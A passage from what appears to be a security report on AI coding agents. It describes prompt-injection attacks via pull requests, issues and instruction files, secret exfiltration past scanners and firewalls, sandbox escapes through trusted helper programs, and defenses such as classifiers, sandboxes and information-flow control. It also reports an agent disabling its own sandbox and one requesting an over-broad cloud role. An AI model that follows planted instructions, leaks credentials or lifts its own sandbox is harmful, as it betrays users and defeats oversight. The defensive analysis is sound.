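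The uncertainty matters most for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, because an attacker can keep opening pull requests. The results for Sonnet 4.5 are firmer. The researchers had another model reword two of the attacks ten ways each. All 20 versions worked in CLAUDE.md, and all 20 failed in the description.

Simulated tests need far fewer resources to repeat, but they missed most of the attacks that worked. The researchers compared live results with predictions from AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, in 69 cases. Fourteen attacks worked on real infrastructure. AgentDojo predicted four of these and the other two predicted none. InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the live results in 80% of cases, more often than AgentDojo, because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed.

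The benchmark misses attacks mainly because its simulated shell has no real files. If a model obeys an instruction to read the stored GitHub token, the simulation returns nothing because no checkout has stored a token there, and the benchmark records the attack as failed.

Simulations can also raise false alarms. A language model proposed an attack in which a malicious error message would get an agent to attach a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it as outsiders, the workflow never started, because when a change comes from a fork, GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow needs.

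### The Cline incident

A hijacked agent can do damage well beyond its own permissions if its workflow shares anything with a more privileged workflow. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how this put the company's publishing credentials at risk.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues, but the workflow shared a cache of reused package downloads with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then replace them with malicious ones. The nightly workflow would then load those entries and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

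The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. *Clinejection*, which he wrote as adnanthekhan, lists three follow-up messages that got no useful reply. The nightly tokens could also publish production versions, which made them more dangerous than their name suggests.

Khan made the flaw public on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. A day later, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

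At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without the user's consent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, citing the security company StepSecurity.

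Khan considers the issue agent the attacker's most obvious way in, but it isn't certain that the attacker got the token through a malicious issue. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly runs that failed between January 31 and February 3. In tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in Khan's malicious issue title every time.

Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. Its pipeline now authenticates to npm for each release, so there is no permanent npm token to steal. The company also confirms that a credential has been revoked by testing the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

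### Comment and Control

Cline had chosen a risky configuration, but vendors' ready-made agents had similar weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack method that the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Guan named it Comment and Control because the attacker both sends instructions and collects stolen credentials through GitHub.

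| Agent | Where the attacker put the instructions | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Google added warnings to the agent's base instructions and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | Hidden comment in an issue that a user then assigned to Copilot | GitHub called it a known limitation of its design and paid $500 |

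Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned commits for tokens and used a firewall to block connections to unfamiliar addresses. According to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, the attack got past all three measures. The shell could still read the secrets from other processes on the same machine. The agent encoded them, so the scanner didn't recognize any tokens, and then pushed them to GitHub, a connection the firewall had to allow.

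Guan considers the other vendors' fixes incomplete too. The command that Anthropic blocked was only one way to read the secrets, and Google's new warnings left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic said its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from forks, which limits the attack through pull request titles but doesn't protect a workflow that starts on new issues, as Cline's did. Many users may be unaware of the problem, because none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's more general Claude Code Action could also expose pipeline secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub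 content.

### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the repositories in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their coding agents. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the agents were running with default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame customer carelessness. In each case, one part of the harness marked something as safe, and another part then gave it more power than that decision allowed for.

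Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's action, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. In the first, the action's checks treated a git command option as harmless text, but git treated it as the name of a program to run. Anthropic then removed shell access, so Meged leaked secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. The third attack leaked secrets through public download counts on Hugging Face. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code could fetch any page on that site without asking. Hugging Face counts certain requests as downloads, so a hijacked agent could encode a secret in its choice of files to fetch, and the attacker could read it from the changes in the counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

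Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (OSV, 2026) covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. In unattended runs, the tool automatically trusted settings in the project folder, even if a stranger had supplied them. In the mode that approves all tool calls, it also ignored detailed limits on shell commands, so a rule that allowed one harmless command allowed every command. Version 0.39.1 enforces those limits and requires projects to mark the folder as trusted. Meged also showed that the agent's shell could read secrets from its parent process, much as in Guan's attack on Copilot.

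In OpenAI's repository, Codex ran twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. Meged got the first run to write malicious instructions into AGENTS.md, and the second run loaded them as trusted guidance. OpenAI then separated the two runs into isolated jobs. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, this protects OpenAI's repository, but other projects with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

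Google gave its flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0, while the Claude Code flaw with a CVE number scored 6.0. This difference doesn't mean that Claude Code was much safer, because the scores come from different versions of the scoring system and the CVE covers only the leak through download counts.

### Pipeline settings as controls

Isbarov and colleagues tested several workflow settings against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also used five harmless review tasks to measure how much the settings reduced usefulness.

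| Setting | Attacks that still work | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the GitHub token at checkout | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Delete Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination of these three measures | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' contributions | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
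| Low-cost combination, trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Turning off token storage takes one line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`) and had no downside in the test, so every project that doesn't need the stored token should do it, whether or not it uses an agent. This doesn't protect the key for the model, which the workflow keeps elsewhere. The low-cost combination also prevents theft of that key, but a description can still cause some models to overlook a flaw, and the attack on costs still works.

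Excluding outside authors stopped every attack in the test because they all came from outsiders. It wouldn't stop a hostile instruction file that the project had already merged. It would also remove much of the benefit for the date library, which relies on strangers to report and fix bugs. Requiring a maintainer's approval before each run protects the agent only until the maintainer approves. The agent is then as exposed as before, so the maintainer should check for changed instruction files before approving.

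Deleting Markdown files removes the project's real guidance and documentation along with the attacker's file. It may also miss instructions in other formats, such as the custom commands that Gemini CLI loads from TOML files. A better approach is to load all agent settings from the base branch. Anthropic advises projects that use `pull_request_target` to keep the base branch in the main folder even when the agent needs the contribution's files. The agent then gets the project's guidance and can still read the contributor's version as material to review. The researchers did not test this setup separately, and it depends on the harness or the workflow covering every place where instructions can be stored. Anthropic's action, for example, leaves subfolders unprotected.

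The protection from Google's fix also depends on how projects use it. Workflows that relied on automatic trust lose their project settings until someone declares the folder trusted. Google tells projects that handle strangers' input to harden the workflow before declaring the folder trusted. A team that skips the hardening to get its pipeline working again loses part of the protection.

The safest practical arrangement for the date library would be to run the review agent in its own job, with no shell and no stored GitHub token, and to have a separate job post the review. The two jobs should not share a writable folder, and neither should share a cache with the workflow that publishes releases. The agent still needs a key for its model, so the maintainers should give it one with a low spending limit.

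## Permission prompts, sandboxes and their failures

Unlike an agent that only reviews pull requests, an agent that fixes bugs needs a shell so that it can run the tests to check its fixes. The maintainer of the date library therefore has to rely on checks that stop harmful commands and on limits to what a command can do once it runs.

Suppose the tests fail with an error message that recommends running a setup script in the repository to install missing time zone data. The agent proposes a command to run the script. Depending on the maintainer's settings, the command may have to pass a rule list, an automated classifier, human approval and restrictions enforced by the operating system.

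### What each check sees

The harness first compares the command with its rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code always allows tools that only read or search. In auto mode, it also allows edits inside the project folder, because they are easy to review in the project's history. Most shell commands go on to the next check unless one of the user's own rules allows them. Such a rule matches only the text of the command, so if the maintainer has permanently allowed the setup script, the rule still applies after somebody changes the script.

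Users also write very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the terminal version had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows everything, because a Python program can start any other program. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

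The classifier is a second language model that replaces the human approver. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness leaves out the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive and wrong, and the tool results, which could contain planted instructions. In the example, the classifier receives the maintainer's request for a bug fix and the agent's command to run a script, but not the error message that recommended the script. It receives the script's contents only if the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, because the text is then part of a tool call.

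When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user. The maintainer knows things the classifier doesn't, for instance that the library has never needed a setup script. But the prompt shows little more than the command and the agent's explanation, so the maintainer would have to open the script to learn what it does.

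The operating system handles every file the script opens, every program it starts and every connection it makes. A sandbox can therefore block a write outside the project folder however the command was worded. But the operating system has no information about the request, so the sandbox can't distinguish reading a settings file to run a test from reading it to steal a key.

### Approval fatigue

Manual approval only works if people read the prompts. Users accepted about 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and 97% according to the company's August figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

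An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines.

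The number of dangerous commands a developer approves each day is

prompts per day × share of prompts that are dangerous × share of dangerous prompts approved.

If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 500 is for a dangerous command, then at the testers' approval rate of 86.4% the developer would approve 100 × 0.002 × 0.864 ≈ 0.17 dangerous commands a day, or about one every six working days. A team of 50 such developers would approve more than eight a day.

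Sandboxes reduce the number of prompts because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without one, but this barely helps unless the sandbox also contains the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use, which would leave the developer in the illustration with 16 prompts a day. If the sandbox safely handled the same share of dangerous commands as of harmless ones, the developer would approve a dangerous one only about every 36 working days. But dangerous commands may be the ones that need something outside the sandbox. If all of them still caused prompts, even a developer who rejected 17% of them, as the testers did early in their sessions, would mistakenly approve one every six days, the same as before.

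### How well automated approval works

A permission checker has two error rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) calls them the miss rate, the share of unauthorized actions that the checker approves, and the false-block rate, the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Blocking every action brings the miss rate to zero, and approving every action does the same for the false-block rate, so a vendor should publish both.

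When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published two error rates for the classifier that screens the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

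The classifier did better in the commissioned experiment, where it blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases often depended on what the user had meant. About one in ten of the planted commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the repository and its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorizing examples.

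In another test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. The results for Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

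Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons, because customers get more work done with fewer interruptions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

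In a test, a broken permission checker can appear to block actions correctly, because the software blocks an action by default when the checker gives an unusable answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that a count of prevented actions doesn't distinguish these default blocks from sound refusals.

### Four ways to confine an agent

A process-level sandbox uses features of the developer's operating system to restrict a command. A container gives programs their own set of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system with its own kernel. A remote environment puts the work on another computer, where the provider normally runs it in a container or virtual machine.

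| Type | Files | Processes | Network | Work it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | Typically allows wide reading but writing only in the project folder | Restricts the command and everything it starts | Can block all addresses except those on a list | Commands that need other local programs or unlisted addresses |
| Container | Shows its own files and any folders the user shares with it | Hides the host's processes | Often open unless the user restricts it | Use of programs and devices on the host |
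| Virtual machine | Shows its own files and any shared folders | Separates processes down to the kernel | The host can filter all traffic | Quick starts, desktop programs and monitoring by company security software |
| Remote environment | Holds a copy of the repository | Cannot reach processes on the laptop | Depends on the provider's settings | Use of local databases, devices and files that the developer hasn't uploaded |

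A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. If a program can read secrets and contact any address, it can send the secrets out. If it has no network access but can write to any file, it can change a startup file so that another program makes the connection later.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's file tools, tool servers and hooks still run directly on the host. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts these too. According to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial guide, the web version keeps Git credentials outside the remote sandbox and uses a proxy to check which branch the agent pushes to.

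Stronger isolation can also hide an agent's activity from security teams. When Anthropic put its Cowork agent in a virtual machine, customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### Command checkers that misread a command

A permission checker can parse a command differently from the shell that runs it. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat presentation, lists 26 ways to slip commands past the checks of 16 coding products, including four each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro. Only seven of the 26 had a CVE number assigned or reserved. In the Gemini CLI example, the checker detected a harmless command that lists a folder's contents but missed a second command, which the shell then ran.

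According to danusminimus in *The Agent Security Paradox*, Cursor's checks looked for separate programs, so they missed commands built into the shell. An attacker could use those commands to change settings that trusted developer tools rely on.

Codex approved one Git command automatically because it normally only displays information. With certain options, the same command had side effects that let an attacker run code. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0.

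A checker should evaluate the whole command, including its options and the folder it runs in, and prompt for approval when it can't interpret any part of it. Adding each newly discovered trick to a list of forbidden commands doesn't fix the underlying problem. Approved commands should still run in a sandbox, so that a misreading does less damage.

### Trusted programs that act on the agent's files

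*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven flaws, including the Codex one. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for developers' machines. In most of the seven cases, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent did not need to break the sandbox itself.

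In one attack on Cursor, the agent replaced a program file in the project's Python environment. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then ran that file to check the project's Python version. Other attacks on Cursor used its Git integration and its support for hooks. In Google's Antigravity editor, the agent could write a task that the editor later ran automatically.

Another attack, which worked on Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, used Docker, a program for running containers. Docker carries out commands through a background service that has extensive rights on the host. An agent that could contact this service could use it to do things the sandbox blocked the agent from doing directly.

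The last flaw was in Antigravity's sandbox itself, which allowed everything that Google hadn't blocked. An operating system has too many features for a blocklist to be complete. A safer sandbox would allow only what the agent needs, as Guan recommended for the tools of pipeline agents.

Cohen and colleagues list fixes for all the flaws in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Google praised the two Antigravity reports but lowered their priority because it considered the attacks hard to carry out. Both attacks required a developer to trust a malicious repository or be deceived in some other way.

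A vendor can run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, or require approval before the agent changes any file that can start a program. Requiring approval would bring back some prompts, but far fewer than asking about every command would. It would also alert developers to a kind of change they rarely expect from a bug fix.

### Editor features that run project settings

Attackers can also put such files in a repository themselves and wait for a developer to open it. Claude Code normally asks whether to trust a folder, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a developer opened a repository to review a pull request, and Claude Code loaded the project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer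 before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

Git can also run scripts automatically at certain points. An attacker could exploit a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-26268) by hiding a second repository inside an ordinary-looking project. When the agent ran a routine Git command there, Git ran the attacker's script. According to Vaughan's *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities*, Cursor 2.5 limits Git operations to the main repository and checks where such scripts are stored.

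Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes a six-month investigation in 2025 in which the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and assistants. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable. Code editors already had many features that run project settings, and once an agent was added, text planted by an attacker could trigger or rewrite those settings.

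A trust prompt is a weak safeguard even when it appears in time. Developers can't do much with a project they don't trust, and when they first open it, they have usually seen nothing that would help them decide whether to trust it.

### Clean-looking repositories that fetch instructions later

The setup script in the date library example resembles an attack that *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated for 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software stopped with an ordinary error message that named a setup command, and the agent ran it. The setup script then fetched text from the internet and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account on that machine.

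The attacker stored the harmful command in a DNS record, part of the system that translates website names into network addresses, so a reviewer or scanner would not find it in the repository. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated that the attack works but didn't measure how often it succeeds.

One recommendation is that agents show the user what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it runs and anything it downloads. This would help against simple scripts, but a longer script could download several more, and the user would again be approving more text than they have time to read.

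A sandbox that blocks outbound connections is a better defense because it works even if nobody recognizes the attack. The attacker's command couldn't connect to the outside. If the sandbox also blocked DNS lookups, the script couldn't fetch the command in the first place. But setup scripts often need to download packages, so the maintainer would have to allow connections to the package registry and nothing else.

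### Built-in browsers

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers of five products. Each vendor had loosened a rule that ordinary browsers enforce, according to Zorz (2026) in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

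| Product | What a malicious page or file could do | Status at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read any file on the computer after one click | No fix; OpenAI said it was working on one |
| VS Code | The same | No fix; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Unclear; Anthropic first rejected the flaw, then accepted another company's report of it |
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command after one press of Enter | Fixed on October 1 |
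| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address to the user and the agent | Fixed in version 1.1.29 |

The status information comes from KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), which also notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined a local page to its project folder but didn't apply the limit to background scripts that the page started. Codex had no such limit. Microsoft considered the trust prompt sufficient protection, but Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that "everyone just hits 'Trust'."

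Until the vendors fix these flaws, developers can open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts them much more tightly.

The Cursor case also exposed a weakness in the sandbox's design. The sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, which nothing on the page had told it to do. A sandbox offers little protection if the agent inside it can request an exception and a tired user can grant it by pressing one key.

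Claude Code similarly has a process outside the sandbox that decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork had no such process, because the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine and nothing there could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside because any failure of the virtual machine made the product unusable, but the code that the agent runs stays inside.

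### What a sandbox cannot judge

The 84% figure counts avoided prompts, and the disclosed flaws show only where sandboxes fail, so neither measures how often sandboxes stop attacks. However, Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products worked, while its own additions failed. Most of Pillar Security's attacks also went around the sandbox rather than breaking through it. This is fairly good evidence that mature isolation can stop a command from directly reaching files and addresses it has no permission to use. It is weaker evidence that whole products are secure, because they surround the isolation with newer software.

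Sandboxes are most valuable when every check based on intent has failed. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request had no mismatch to detect, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file or to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft regardless of the prompt.

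Attackers can similarly get around network restrictions by sending stolen data through an approved address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. A file that an attacker placed in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account through the approved address. Anthropic then closed this route by adding a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. Copilot's firewall had the same gap because it had to allow connections to GitHub.

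A sandbox is even less help when the agent misuses access it was supposed to have. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud provider would have let either role assignment through. The classifier blocked the action because it didn't match what the person had asked for. A narrower credential could also have prevented it.

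The same action can be authorized at one time and unauthorized at another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds until someone withdraws that authority. The refund command looks the same before and after the withdrawal, so a checker needs the agent's current permissions to tell whether the command is allowed.

Users can make permission checking easier by naming what the agent may change. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* treats an action as authorized only if everything it explicitly targets, such as a job or a branch, is on the user's approved list. Permission checkers made better decisions when they were given the scope explicitly. The date library's maintainer could write that the agent may change one named branch and nothing else on GitHub.

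But users can't foresee everything a task will require. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. If the maintainer's list is too short, the agent will keep stopping to ask, and the maintainer will be tempted to approve much broader permissions.

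## Credentials, private data and limits on where data can flow

A maintainer who grants an agent broad permissions to avoid interruptions also increases what an attacker can do. How much the attacker can steal depends on which secrets the agent can reach and where it can send them.

### What an agent can reach and how data gets out

On a developer's laptop, an agent's commands normally inherit the environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to each program and often include access keys. The commands can also open the .env files where projects keep passwords, the SSH keys in the user's home folder, the configuration files of cloud tools and the token that Git uses to push code. In many companies, the source code itself is also secret. Secrets can enter the agent's context without the agent looking for them, for example when a failed test prints a database password.

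Data can leave through comments, commits, pull requests, public build logs and web requests. Even a request that only reads a page can carry a secret, because the agent can put the secret in the web address, which the server can record. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

In 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's Antigravity editor, which Willison includes in his collection of posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”. The attack used instructions hidden in tiny print in an online integration guide. The agent read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's project, and sent them out by opening a malicious web page in its built-in browser.

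### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection," argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. GitHub's official tool server had all three. It could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

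Vendors usually respond to such reports by closing the route the data took. This doesn't help users who combine tools from several suppliers, because no vendor controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid having all three conditions at once.

The agent that fixes the February 29 bug meets all three conditions in its usual setup. It reads a stranger's issue, can open the maintainer's credentials file and can post to GitHub. Removing any one condition would prevent the theft, but the work the agent could no longer do depends on which condition is removed.

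To remove private data, the maintainer could run the agent in a container with a copy of the public repository and no credentials. The agent could still read the issue, search the web, reproduce the crash and fix it. But it could not open the pull request, test against a real customer database or work on a bug that involves a private repository. An open-source project loses little this way, but a company can't use this arrangement for its secret code.

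To remove untrusted content, the maintainer reads the issue and describes the crash to the agent in their own words. The agent can then keep its credentials and even publish a release, but it can no longer sort new issues, review outsiders' pull requests, look up an error message online or try an unfamiliar package. Untrusted content is also the hardest condition to remove completely, because the project's existing packages contain text by outsiders too.

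If the agent can't communicate outward, it can read both the issue and private code, and it leaves its fix on the disk. It can't download packages, search the web, run tests that need an outside service or open the pull request. The maintainer also has to read the fix before publishing it, since planted text may have made the agent copy a password into the code.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An agent with no secrets can still delete files or add a backdoor, which Willison's conditions don't cover. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends them. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in a session:

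- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

Meta's example of a coding agent can access sensitive systems or private data and can change state or communicate externally, because it runs code across a company's internal systems. To limit the agent's exposure to untrusted input, the company filters everything that enters the context by who wrote it, and people review items that the filter has wrongly held back. Meta also allows an agent to switch to a different combination of these three properties partway through a session if it can't switch back. For example, it could research a problem on the web and then lose its external connection before it accesses any internal system.

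In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed the rule for covering changes of state. He later added an objection that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although it can cause harm without any private data. For example, an agent might read strangers' issues and be able to merge code into the date library. Whether it breaks the rule depends on whether the maintainers count the main branch as a sensitive system. Meta cautions that satisfying the rule isn't enough and that agents should also have no more access than they need.

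### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

A system can also keep all three abilities if it splits them between models. In the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model chooses the actions and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but can't call tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's outputs in variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

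Suppose the maintainer asks for an emailed summary of the day's issues. The privileged model doesn't need the text of the issues to plan how to fetch them, summarize them and send the summary. An instruction planted in an issue could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information against a security policy before each tool call. If the policy requires recipients to come from the user, the software won't send a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's issue, even if the model that read the issue followed every malicious instruction in it.

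This approach doesn't suit bug fixing well, because an agent can't plan a fix before it has identified the problem. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict separation in which the reading model could pass no information about the bug report to the acting model. This setup solved none of 232 bugs.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, the model returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the suspicious files and lines, with each file identified by a number. A planning model uses this to write three possible plans. A quarantined judge returns the number of the best one, and the privileged agent carries it out. An attacker who writes a hostile issue can still send the agent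 to the wrong lines, but can't pass it written instructions.

Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, allows short sentences. The reading model sees the acting model's work so far and sends hints of at most 100 characters, which a detector screens. They had observed that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to be long, so the length limit makes an attack less likely to get through, but unlike the fixed list, it offers no guarantee.

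Both bug-fixing designs protect the acting model only from instructions planted in the bug report. The model still reads the repository and the output of its commands directly, so instructions planted in a source file or an error message could reach it.

### A formal rule for data flows

Information-flow control tracks the origin of data throughout a task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people or systems that may read the data. If an output depends on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its labels are

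integrity = T if every *x*ᵢ is T, and otherwise U;

readers = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ).

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only those who may read every input may read the result. The harness can then enforce two policies:

1. Integrity: carry out a consequential action only if its integrity label is T.
2. Confidentiality: send data to a set of recipients *Q* only if *Q* ⊆ readers(data).

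The second policy doesn't stop planted text from influencing the agent, but it limits where the agent can send data.

Kim and colleagues apply these labels to shell commands. Flowsh, their experimental shell, doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It records which files the command opens, sends all network traffic through a proxy, and holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them. In their tests, a command could send data to destination *q* if

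integrity = T or *q* ∈ readers.

The first alternative lets a user share private data on purpose, as long as nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. Changes to protected files, such as the scripts that Git runs automatically, require T.

The following table applies the rule to the date bug. It assumes the maintainer has labeled the library's files as trusted and public, and the cloud credentials as readable only by the maintainer.

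| Step | Label of the context afterward | What the agent can do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer requests a fix | T, everyone | Edit any file that the sandbox allows and contact GitHub |
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | U, everyone | Edit the date code and comment on GitHub, but not change Git's automatic scripts |
| Planted text leads the agent to open the credentials file | U, maintainer only | Edit the date code, but not contact GitHub |
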